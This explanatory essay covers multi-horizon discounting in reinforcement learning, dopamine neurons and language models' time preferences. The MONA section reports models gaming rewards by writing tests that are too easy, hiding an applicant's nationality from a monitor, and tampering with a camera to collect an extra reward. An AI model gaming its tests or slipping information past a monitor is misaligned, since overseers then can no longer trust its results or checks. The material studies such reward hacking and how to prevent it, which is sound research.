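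Doubling the second part gives the short-horizon value a negative weight. The discount curve becomes 2 × 0.99ᵗ − 0.9ᵗ, which rises from 1 for an immediate reward to 1.52 at 17 steps, so the agent would rather receive the same reward 17 steps later than now. Anyone who adjusts the parts should therefore convert them back into a discount curve and check that it never rises.

Kalweit, Huegle and Boedecker (2019), in *Composite Q-learning*, split a value by number of steps instead of by discount factor. One part predicts the rewards of the first n steps and the other predicts all later rewards. With a steady reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and n = 10, the parts are 9.6 and 90.4. Both parts predict rewards under the policy that is best for the full return, not one chosen for the first ten steps alone. The algorithm is identical to Q-learning if both parts and their total learn at the same rate. With separate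 rates, a deep-learning version needed less data than TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on several simulated robot tasks.

### A gate that weights horizons by state

Fixed mixing weights give the agent the same discount curve in every state. The agent in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* instead learns weights that depend on the state. It has ten heads. Nine have effective horizons that double from 2 steps to 512, and the tenth has γ = 1. All ten learn from the combined agent's behaviour using a form of Sarsa. A small network called a gate computes ten positive weights from the state, which add up to 1, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the heads' values.

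The researchers gave the agent three grid-world tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each. The table shows which horizons worked best for agents with only one, and which ones the gate favored in ten runs with different seeds.

| Task | Rewards | Best single horizons | Horizons the gate favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 and 32 steps | Mostly 2 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | A goal worth 40, and 40 lava cells that give −0.1 each | 32 to 512 steps | 8 to 512 steps in all but two seeds |
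| Four rooms | A jackpot worth 36 that disappears after a time limit, and eight items worth 0.5 each | 128 steps, with 32 to 128 competitive | 128 steps in two seeds, 64 in one, 32 in one and worse choices in five |

The paper accounts for only nine of the ten seeds in four rooms, and in most of those the gate favored a horizon that does poorly on its own. The agent still earned 36 to 40 points per episode, out of a maximum of 40 in each task. In four rooms, it learned to reach the jackpot, worth 36 points, in every seed but collected the smaller items less reliably. The researchers suggest that poor weights could partly explain this, and that the agent may have had too little time left after reaching the jackpot.

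In some seeds, the combined agent reached the jackpot when an ordinary Sarsa agent with the discount factor that the gate favored did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the mixture captures more than the best single discount factor. But the combined agent had also practised two earlier tasks that resemble parts of the third, and it kept the values it learned there. Training a single-horizon agent on the same sequence would show how much of the success comes from that practice. The researchers also helped the agent switch tasks by resetting its exploration and learning rates at the start of each task and tuning the learning rate for each one.

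### What the gate's training signal favors

The gate learns by reducing the square of this error:

δ = r + Q_mix(s′, a′) − Q_mix(s, a)

Here r is the reward and Q_mix is the weighted sum of the heads. The formula averages over the next action a′, drawn from the policy. It has no discount factor because the goal is to maximise the agent's total undiscounted reward.

If a head correctly predicts its own discounted return, its value for the current state equals, on average, the reward r plus γ times its value for the next state. Its undiscounted error therefore averages (1 − γ) times the next state's value, which is zero at γ = 1. So if every head were accurate, the signal would favor the head with γ = 1 in every task, whichever horizon led to the best behavior.

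The paper's appendix proves that the gate finds the best horizon under certain assumptions. Two of these are that every head has converged to its correct value and that the head with the best horizon has the smallest undiscounted error. Because one head uses γ = 1, both assumptions can hold only if γ = 1 is the best choice. The proof therefore can't explain why the gate should settle on 16 or 32 steps for foraging.

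In practice, the heads are inaccurate. They receive the agent's position and direction as input but not which items it has collected, so the same position can be worth 30 points at one time and nothing at another. Long-horizon heads must predict more of this variation. The signal probably reflects a tradeoff between the advantage of a long horizon and the errors of long-horizon predictions, which would explain the shorter horizons in foraging.

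The signal can also favor a very short horizon just because that head's values are close to zero. About 100 steps before a single reward of 1, an accurate head with a horizon of 128 steps has an undiscounted error of about 0.004, while a head with γ = 0.5 has almost none. The γ = 0.5 head's action gaps are also close to zero, so it gives the agent no useful guidance. The error measures whether successive values agree, not whether the heads rank the actions correctly. Comparing each head's undiscounted error with the score of an agent that follows that head alone would show how often the two measures favor different horizons.

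A gate like this suits a designer who cares only about the total score and uses discounting to help the agent learn. If the discount curve is meant to express how much delay matters, the gate replaces the designer's choice with a learned one that can vary by state.

### Timescales in dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain appear to signal an error like the one that trains a value head, firing more when events turn out better than predicted. In the standard account, they all help learn one value with one discount factor. Masset, Tano and colleagues tested whether individual neurons have different discount factors in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025).

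Eight mice were trained to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded 78 neurons, confirmed as dopamine neurons by making them respond to light, and analysed the 50 that met their criteria. On average, a neuron responded less to an odour that signalled a longer delay, but some neurons' responses fell much faster than others'. The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Discount factors one standard deviation below and above the average correspond to half-lives of about 0.7 and 2.7 seconds.

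Exponential curves fit the neurons' responses better than hyperbolic ones. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single neurons, but Masset and colleagues argue that its use of unexpected rewards for the zero-delay case probably biased the result. If single neurons discount exponentially, hyperbolic choices could come from mixing their exponential curves.

In a second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received a reward after 7.35 seconds. Of 90 dopamine neurons in 13 mice, 53 became more active as the reward approached and 32 became less active. A model in which the neurons share one value function but have different discount factors reproduced both patterns. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task had a rank correlation of 0.45. This suggests that the timescale is partly a property of the cell, although the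 correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some of that is probably measurement noise.

Other recordings also show a range of timescales. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, report that the neurons together represent when a reward may come and how large it may be. Their supplement lists 43 identified neurons from six mice, 17 from one animal. Sousa (2024) describes the underlying model, whose code adapts to the statistics of the environment, in a doctoral thesis. In rats, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found that dopamine signals have different horizons in different parts of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The signals were slowest in the ventral striatum and fastest in the dorsolateral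 striatum.

A set of values with different horizons can be useful without being summed. Suppose a single reward has a value of 1.00 under a head with γ = 0.5 and 3.24 under one with γ = 0.9. Their ratio, 3.24, equals (0.9/0.5)², so the reward is two steps away and its size is 4. Neither value alone can distinguish a large, distant reward from a small, near one. Masset and colleagues decoded the timing of the water from the neurons' responses in a similar way, and the decoding failed when they shuffled the neurons' identities.

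Masset and colleagues' simulated agents also pass the separate values to another network instead of adding them. In a maze from their 2023 preprint, one choice required looking far ahead and another required ignoring distant, noisy rewards. They report that, with limited experience, the agent chose correctly 83% of the time with one discount factor and 94% with two.

These findings don't establish how the brain combines its timescales when an animal makes a choice. The mice in both of Masset and colleagues' tasks never had to choose between an earlier and a later reward. Licking before the reward, which the researchers used to measure how steeply the animals discounted delay, did not correlate with the neurons' discount factors in either task. A model in which each neuron contributes to a separate value function fitted the corridor data about as well as the model with a shared one, so it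 isn't clear how many values the brain learns. Masset and colleagues say it is an open question how the brain recruits neurons with different timescales.

How an animal combines the values could matter as much as the timescales. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) model an animal as many small agents with different discount factors that vote on the action, and the animal as a whole discounts roughly hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues average the values instead. Suppose half of the neurons have a discount factor of 0.5 per step and half 0.9, and the animal can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 after three steps. Waiting is worth 0.19 to the first group and 1.09 to the second. An animal that averages the values values waiting at 0.64, so it takes the reward now. An animal that follows one randomly chosen neuron waits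 half the time, and one that recruits only the long-horizon neurons always waits. Recording the same neurons while animals make such choices could help distinguish these possibilities.

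## Shortening a component's horizon to limit its influence

A designer can shorten a component's horizon to stop the agent from working toward that component's later rewards. This is useful when the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants, because some ways of exploiting the measure take several steps to set up.

### What a discount factor of zero rules out

Suppose an unwanted plan lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 now and brings a reward of R from one component after ten steps. The plan raises the agent's discounted return if Rγ¹⁰ is more than 0.1. At γ = 0.99 a reward of 0.12 is enough, and at γ = 0.9 a reward of 0.29 is enough. At γ = 0.5 the reward has to be more than 102. Lowering γ therefore makes the plan harder to justify, but only γ = 0 rules it out for every possible reward.

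A fixed cutoff has a similar effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, and suggests this limit as a safety feature. If the reward function is wrong about events that can happen only in the far future, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety.

Shortening a component's horizon restrains only that component. If a long-horizon component also gains from the plan, it can still make the plan worth choosing. The shortened component also keeps its full influence over the current step, because an immediate reward counts in full at any γ. In the work-and-play example, the play component would still determine every step the replanning agent takes if play's γ fell from 0.5 to 0. To make a component count less in everyday choices, the designer has to lower its explicit weight.

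### Replacing foresight with approval

Many tasks need some foresight, so an agent that ignores all later rewards may be useless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, supply the foresight from outside the agent. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). At each step the agent takes the action with the highest sum of two rewards:

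r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the ordinary reward for the step, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. Both rewards have a γ of 0, but r_A still reflects the action's expected effects on later steps because the overseer's estimate includes them.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and it is multi-step if at least two steps are necessary. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward at the end reinforces the steps that set it up, whereas under MONA each of those steps earns only its own reward and approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their causal model, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but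 not later ones. The agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

In principle, optimizing one step at a time needn't reduce performance. If the approval equals the expected return from the next state under the best policy, then r_I + r_A is the optimal action value, and choosing the action that maximizes it at each step is optimal. If the approval equals the expected return from following an expert, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But the approval has to reflect what the designer wants, because a perfect forecast of a flawed reward would lead the agent back to the exploit.

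### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three environments built to make reward hacking easy to observe. They gave both methods the same rewards to isolate the effect of the horizon. Unlike MONA, ordinary reinforcement learning credited earlier steps with later rewards.

In the first environment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The first step earns a reward for valid and correct tests, weighted a tenth as much as the reward for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were too easy, so that poor code would pass. Neither reward favors thorough tests, so MONA only removed the incentive to write easy ones. The model probably wrote better tests under MONA because of its earlier training.

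In the second, a language model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalises summaries that reveal the applicant's nationality. In the constructed data, nationality predicts the correct answer every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote summaries that conveyed nationality in a disguised form, which the monitor almost never penalised. Changing only the stated nationality sharply lowered that agent's score but barely changed the MONA agent's.

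The third is a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent should push only one box into a hole. It can interfere with a camera to push in a second box and collect another reward of 1. The penalty per step is only 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so pushing in the second box is always worthwhile if there is time.

| Environment | Steps per episode | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
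| Tests and code | 2 | Higher measured reward, worse code on held-out tests | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Loan decisions | 2 | Well above 0.4, using nationality | About 0.4, without using nationality |
| Grid with camera | Up to 50 | Exploit in 91.5% of cases, intended behavior in 7.7% | Exploit in 0.0%, intended behavior in 99.9% |

The percentages for the grid come from Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, who calculated them from the original experiment's published data.

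In the programming task, agents trained with either method tried the exploit during training, so a failure to discover it doesn't explain the MONA agents' results there. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training in the grid with an agent that always interfered with the camera. It unlearned the exploit and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is good evidence that the shorter horizon removed the incentive to use the exploits.

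### When the approval is poor

In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues varied the accuracy of the approval and the number of steps over which the agent optimised its rewards. With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and longer horizons made the exploit more likely. With noisy approval, the one-step agent often failed the task. A longer horizon helped, and even with a lot of noise, at least one setting gave good performance without the exploit. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it exploited the camera less than it did with very noisy approval.

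The agent could safely look further ahead when the exploit took more steps to set up. But a designer rarely knows how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes. A short horizon also doesn't guarantee safety, because the first step of a long exploit may happen to earn reward on its own.

Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities of intended behavior and of the exploit, and the approval was the difference between these probabilities. The best agent never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its average return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets for wandering for 50 steps without scoring. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly used one seed per setting. An agent that usually fails the task has little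 opportunity to exploit it, so these runs don't show whether learned approval would stay safe with more training.

Approval that depends on outcomes can bring the exploit back even if the agent's γ stays at 0. In one version of the loan task, a separate, fixed model made a decision from each summary, and the approval depended on whether that decision matched the biased data. The reward for the summary therefore included the result of the next step, and the agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge whether an action seems sensible without observing its outcome. Even a forecast of the outcome can bring the exploit back if the forecaster is more capable than the overseer. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the disguised information and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary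 without knowing why it works.

MONA also can't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing code that handles only the cases in the tests. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable harm. If one step is a language model's whole answer, setting γ to 0 doesn't restrain planning within that answer.

Even when the approval is good, the agent won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised developers to try better monitoring before using MONA on the systems of the time.

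### How selection restores a long horizon

The main objection to relying on γ = 0 is that something outside the learner can reward foresight. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
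|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. A learner with a γ of 0 should always defect. Cooperation is the unwanted result in this test because it means the agent is acting for a later reward.

Learners with γ = 0 almost always defected when Krueger and colleagues trained them with a basic policy-gradient method. The outcome often changed when they added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It works against the short horizon as follows:

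1. The learners start with different tendencies to cooperate.
2. Each learner's own updates push it toward defecting, which always earns 0.5 more immediately.
3. A learner that usually cooperates also benefits from having cooperated on the previous step. It earns about 0 per step, while a habitual defector earns −0.5.
4. At the end of each interval, the selection process ranks the learners by their latest reward and copies the best ones, including their tendency to cooperate.
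5. If selection acts faster than the learners' own updates, cooperation spreads.

A learner that has just switched to defecting earns 0.5, more than any cooperator, but only for one step. Suppose five learners all cooperate and selection happens after every step. One switches to defecting, and selection copies it once. Two steps after the switch, both defectors earn −0.5 and the three cooperators earn 0, so selection starts to replace the defectors.

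Larger populations and shorter intervals between selections made cooperation more common. Larger populations are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals allow more rounds of selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer learning process that adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which supports the idea that the outer process supplies the longer horizon.

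Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, which suggests that it also does so through a second mechanism. A learner's current behavior is correlated with its previous action, so learners that usually cooperate score higher even when the comparison covers a single reward.

The same correlation can mislead a learner without selection. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 cooperated most of the time. It could not observe its previous action and usually repeated it, so it mostly received 0 for cooperating after it had cooperated and −0.5 for defecting after it had defected. It therefore attributed the benefit of its previous cooperation to its current cooperation. This happened only with specially chosen starting conditions; otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

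### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, it raises the score of the rival that arrives in that copy next, so selection no longer favors cooperation.

With context swapping, cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without selection, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The method worked less well with ten learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

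Context swapping failed in a more complex simulation of a news recommender. The recommender learned to predict which articles users would click, but showing an article also changed users' interests and how likely they were to return. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because the user populations in the copies of the environment diverge and may need different recommendations.

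Population-based training is an unusually strong form of selection because it copies the learners' parameters many times during training. Choosing the best of a few finished agents probably has a weaker effect, but it can still matter. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents on the loan task with MONA and keeps the one with the highest decision score. If one of them has by chance learned to pass on nationality, it can score above 0.4, and the developer will pick it. Farquhar and colleagues did not tune their settings to maximise any particular measure, so it is unclear how well MONA would work under strong selection.

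### Checking that a component is short-sighted

The designer should first check which γ the training code applies to the component. Setting γ to 0 in one value head doesn't shorten the component's horizon if the code later combines the rewards and discounts them all at 0.99. The designer should also check whether the reward itself includes outcomes from later steps, as it did in the failed version of the loan task.

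The next check is how far back each reward can reinforce earlier actions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scores each reply in a conversation separately, and the reward for the whole conversation is the average of these scores. Scoring replies separately therefore doesn't make this a one-step reward. In a conversation of ten replies, nine tenths of the reward comes from replies after the first, so the first reply can gain from its effects on all of them. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation improved and then declined. Some of the exploits also appeared when the model trained on single replies, so a shorter horizon would not have removed them.

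Finally, the designer should list every point at which a person or program compares agents and keeps some of them, and note the period each comparison covers. These points include tuning settings, choosing between seeds and picking a saved version from partway through training. Agent57, for example, chooses between its policies by their undiscounted scores over whole games, even when their discount factors are low.

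The designer can test the whole process on the prisoner's dilemma, which takes little compute, by setting γ to 0 and training agents with the same tuning and selection as in the real task. If the resulting agents mostly cooperate, the process can reward foresight even with γ at 0. If they defect, the real task could still reveal an incentive that this game doesn't, so the designer should also check the trained agent for actions that sacrifice immediate reward for a later gain.

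## Estimating horizons and weights from behaviour

An observer who can't inspect an agent's settings has to infer them from its choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to do this by searching for rewards that would produce the observed behaviour. When an agent has several value components, the observer has to estimate a reward and a discount factor for each one. Applying an explicit weight to a component affects choices in the same way as scaling its reward, so "reward" in this section means the reward multiplied by its weight.

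### Fitting a reward and a discount factor to each component

Zhang and colleagues fitted both numbers for each component in their model of people walking through a virtual room. At each step, the walker has 16 directions to choose from, and the value of a direction is the sum of the rγᵈ terms for all the objects in the room:

Q(s, a) = Σₖ Σᵢ rₖ γₖ^dᵢ(a)

Here k runs over the components, i runs over the objects that belong to component k, and dᵢ(a) is the distance to object i after a step in direction a. The formula assumes that the walker would go straight to the object.

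People don't always take the direction with the highest value, so the model turns values into probabilities with a *softmax* rule:

P(a | s) = exp(ηQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ(s, b))

The constant η measures how closely choices follow values. At η = 1, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a direction as one whose value is lower by 1. Doubling η has the same effect as doubling every reward, so researchers can estimate only the relative sizes of the rewards from behaviour alone. Zhang and colleagues set η to 1 and report rewards that add up to 1.

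The best estimates are those that give the recorded choices the highest probability. The search has three steps:

1. Choose a discount factor for each component from a grid of values between 0 and 1.
2. Keep these fixed and find the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. This part is easy because Q is proportional to the rewards, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.
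3. Repeat this for every combination on the grid and keep the best result.

With three components and a grid spacing of 0.01, the search takes about a million fits. In a simulated grid world, the method accurately recovered the true rewards and discount factors given enough data. This confirms that the search works for agents that choose as the model assumes, but people may choose differently.

### The walking experiment

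The 25 participants wore headsets that displayed a room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres. A grey path led across the room to a goal, among 12 blue spheres (targets) and 12 red cubes (obstacles). Participants received four instructions in turn: follow the path, follow it and avoid obstacles, follow it and collect targets, and do all three. They received no payment. Hitting a target played a fanfare when the instructions included collecting targets, and hitting an obstacle played a buzzer when they included avoiding obstacles.

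Each person crossed the room four times under each instruction, with a new arrangement of objects every time. The researchers fitted the model to three crossings, each containing about 100 decisions, and tested it on the fourth. They divided the floor into squares 0.572 metres wide, about the length of one step in the headset, and distances here are in these steps.

The table gives the average estimates for the fourth instruction, which covered all three components. The last three columns give the action gap between a step straight toward a single object and a step straight away from it, r(γᵈ⁻¹ − γᵈ⁺¹), which measures how strongly the object steers the walker. For obstacles, stepping away has the higher value.

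| Component | r | γ | Effective horizon | Gap at 2 steps | Gap at 5 steps | Gap at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path (one point on it) | 0.398 | 0.936 | 15.6 steps (8.9 m) | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Target | 0.180 | 0.768 | 4.3 steps (2.5 m) | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Obstacle | 0.422 | 0.679 | 3.1 steps (1.8 m) | 0.154 | 0.048 | 0.007 |

Obstacles have the largest reward in absolute terms, more than twice that of targets. But their value fades faster with distance, and beyond 6.9 steps, or about 4 metres, a target's value is larger in magnitude than that of an obstacle at the same distance. For steering, the crossover comes later, at about 10 steps or 5.8 metres, because a steeper value curve creates a larger difference in value between directions.

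Both crossovers are extrapolations. Zhang and colleagues think walkers most likely decide on a direction when an object is one to two metres away, where obstacles outweigh targets on either measure. At 7 steps, a target and an obstacle each have a value of only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a point on the path. The 4-metre crossover is also uncertain, since raising or lowering the obstacles' γ by its standard error of 0.019 moves it to 5.1 or 3.2 metres.

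The estimates carried over well from one instruction to another. Zhang and colleagues predicted the discount factors and rewards for the fourth instruction from those for the second and third, taking the obstacle values from one, the target values from the other and the average for the path. The predicted discount factors were 0.928 for the path, 0.773 for targets and 0.689 for obstacles, all within 0.01 of those in the table. The rewards matched equally well. This suggests that the estimates reflect something stable about the walkers. However, the estimates for objects that the instructions made irrelevant were not stable, so a component's horizon may be hard to measure when the agent has little reason to act on that component.

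### Whether separate discount factors improve the predictions

To test the model, the researchers placed it in the same positions as each walker and measured the angle between its preferred direction and the one the walker took. Random directions would be off by 90 degrees on average.

| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rewards and discount factors | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |
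| Unit rewards, fitted discount factors | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
| Fitted rewards, γ = 0.99 for all | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| Fitted rewards, γ = 0.5 for all | 21.5° | 36.0° | 34.2° | 39.1° |
| Fitted rewards, γ = 0.1 for all | 31.7° | 39.4° | 36.2° | 41.4° |

The full model did best when all three components were involved. It beat the best model with a fixed γ by 4 degrees, and each average has a standard error of about 1 degree. Several models did about equally well under the first two instructions.

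The comparison shows that the choice of discount factor matters, but not that people have a separate one for each component. The fixed models used 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99, while the fitted values for the fourth instruction lie between 0.68 and 0.94. A shared γ of 0.8 or 0.9 might have done nearly as well as three separate ones. The comparison did not include a model with fitted rewards and one fitted γ for all components.

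The model with unit rewards counts a target as 1 and an obstacle as −1, so it ignores how much each component mattered to the walker. It was still only about 2 degrees worse than the full model under the fourth instruction. Its fitted discount factors probably made up for some of the missing information about rewards.

The estimates also depend on choices the researchers made by hand, including the list of components and the rule for summing them. Zhang and colleagues note that nearly half of the participants' glances fell on parts of the room other than the path and the objects. The participants may therefore have been attending to things the model leaves out, although the researchers think these had little effect on where they walked.

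### Why different settings can fit the same behaviour

A large reward with a short horizon can produce the same choice as a small reward with a long one. Suppose an agent will give up at most 0.5 of immediate reward for a prize three steps away. An observer can infer only that rγ³ = 0.5, where r is the size of the prize and γ is the discount factor. A prize of 4 with γ = 0.5 fits, and so do 0.69 with γ = 0.9 and 0.52 with γ = 0.99. If the prize is ten steps away, the most the agent would give up for it is very different in the three cases: 0.004, 0.24 and 0.47.

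*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies how far extra observations can resolve this. It considers several experts who share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, doctors may agree on what they want for a patient on a ventilator, but some give more weight to the short term and try to wean the patient off it sooner.

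If the experts choose by a softmax rule, each expert's probability of taking each action in each state gives the observer one equation. The unknowns are a reward for every state and, for each expert, a value for every state. Each additional expert adds as many equations per state as there are actions, but only one unknown per state. With enough experts, the equations usually have no solution under the wrong discount factors, so the observer can rule those factors out.

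In the simplest of the three test problems, observing two experts was not enough to identify their discount factors. For every pair of discount factors on a grid, some reward function reproduced both experts' behaviour exactly. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks, so a perfect fit to past behaviour was weak evidence that the inferred rewards and discount factors were right. In all three problems, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour of three experts.

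This result assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state. Yao and colleagues' practical algorithms are less exact. In the simplest problem, one algorithm estimated the three discount factors as about 0, 0.35 and 1, which put the experts in the right order but did not match the true values. An observer can therefore be more confident about which horizon is longer than about the exact lengths. The methods also don't yet cover agents that differ in both rewards and horizons, which Yao and colleagues leave for future work. A single agent with several value components presents a similar difficulty, and an observer sees only the choices that the components produce together.

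### What unlimited data cannot reveal

Some of the ambiguity remains however long the observer watches. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) analyses agents with any discount curve, including those that result from mixing several horizons of one reward.

In their main example, a person can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home at either of the first two steps for 0. The person discounts a reward after t steps by 1/(1 + t). At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

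What the person does depends on how they handle this reversal:

- A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan, joins and exercises. This is a committed agent.
- A *naïve* person joins and then goes home. This is a replanning agent.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees the reversal and never joins.

An observer who sees someone stay at home can't tell whether that person is sophisticated or has no interest in exercise. Estimating a discount curve therefore requires an assumption about how the agent plans, and the wrong assumption can lead to wrong estimates of the agent's rewards.

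Even when the discount curve and planning method are known, the rewards remain ambiguous. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can open a gate or take 0.7 immediately. Opening the gate might give a reward of 0.9 immediately, or only a reward of 1 on the next step. Both are worth 0.9, so the agent opens the gate equally often in either case. With γ = 0.5, the gate would still be worth 0.9 if its reward were immediate, but only 0.5 if it came a step later, in which case the agent would usually take the 0.7 instead.

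Skalse and Abate prove that in almost every finite task whose episodes must end, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the agent's own discount curve but different behaviour under a curve that treats the first step of delay differently. So an observer can't learn what an agent would do with a shorter horizon just by watching it in one such task, no matter how long they watch.

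The proof allows any reward in any state. Zhang and colleagues avoid much of the ambiguity by assuming that each component gives one fixed reward, and only on contact with an object. If this assumption is wrong, it can bias the estimated discount factor. For instance, if walkers dislike being within a metre of an obstacle, the model can represent that only through r and γ. The fitted γ would then partly measure how much space people like to keep around them, rather than how far ahead they look.

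### Designing choices that separate reward from horizon

An observer who can set up the choices has an advantage over one who can only watch, and the most useful thing to vary is the delay, with the reward kept fixed. Suppose the settings of the animal with two drives are unknown, and a tester offers it a choice between one step of shelter after d steps and a small amount of food now. The tester adjusts the amount of food until the animal chooses each option half the time. Because the food arrives immediately, the discount factor for food has no effect, and the amount measures the current value of the delayed shelter.

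If the animal is indifferent at an amount m₁ for a delay of d₁ and at m₂ for a delay of d₂, then

γ = (m₂/m₁)^(1/(d₂ − d₁)) and r = m₁/γ^d₁

The safety drive receives 0.2 per step of shelter with γ = 0.99, so the amounts are 0.181 for a delay of 10 steps and 0.121 for 50 steps. The formulas then give γ = 0.99 and r = 0.2. To measure the food drive's horizon, the tester would instead offer delayed food against immediate shelter.

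The delays have to be far enough apart. If the ratio m₂/m₁ is off by 5% in either direction, the example with delays of 10 and 50 steps gives an effective horizon of between 89 and 114 steps instead of 100. With delays of 10 and 14 steps, the same error could give an estimate of γ above 1. A long horizon therefore can't be measured with short delays, even if the tester repeats the question many times.

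A third delay tests whether a single discount factor is enough. If it is, the animal should be indifferent at 0.148 when the delay is 30 steps. A clearly lower amount would suggest that the discount curve is steep at first and flatter later, as with hyperbolic discounting or a mixture of several horizons.

Delaying both options together is the right way to look for reversals, but it is less informative because the crossover delay depends only on the ratio of the two discount factors and the ratio of the rewards. For example, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 have the same ratio as 0.5 and 0.55, so with the same rewards, both pairs reverse the choice at the same delay.

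The tester also has to make sure that later rewards are as certain to arrive as earlier ones, because a constant risk of losing a reward affects choices in the same way as discounting. Finally, the tester can check the fitted settings on another kind of choice. Settings fitted to choices between single delayed rewards should also predict how the animal chooses between stays of different lengths.

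### Language models' choices between money now and later

Large language models have no separate value heads to inspect, so researchers have to estimate their time preferences from choices. The most careful measurement is in *EconEvals*, where Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. Within each delay, they raised the later sum in small increments, so they varied amount and delay separately. They repeated each of the 240 choices 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions.

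For each model, they found the annual interest rate that best matched all its choices. A reliability score shows how closely the choices fit that rate, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. Dividing 1 by the rate gives an approximate effective horizon in years.

| Model | Implied annual rate | Effective horizon | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 26 years | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 20 years | 0.98 |
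| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 19 years | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 9 years | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 9 years | 0.80 |

Of the 16 models, GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest. Newer models were generally more reliable. When the prompt included an interest rate, every model tested applied it correctly in at least 94% of cases, so the differences between models are unlikely to come from poor arithmetic. Giving the user any of 36 names barely changed the results.

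These rates are stable, but they may not measure how much a model discounts its own goals. The models were choosing on behalf of a user, and they could have based a rate of about 5% on savings account interest without preferring earlier rewards themselves.

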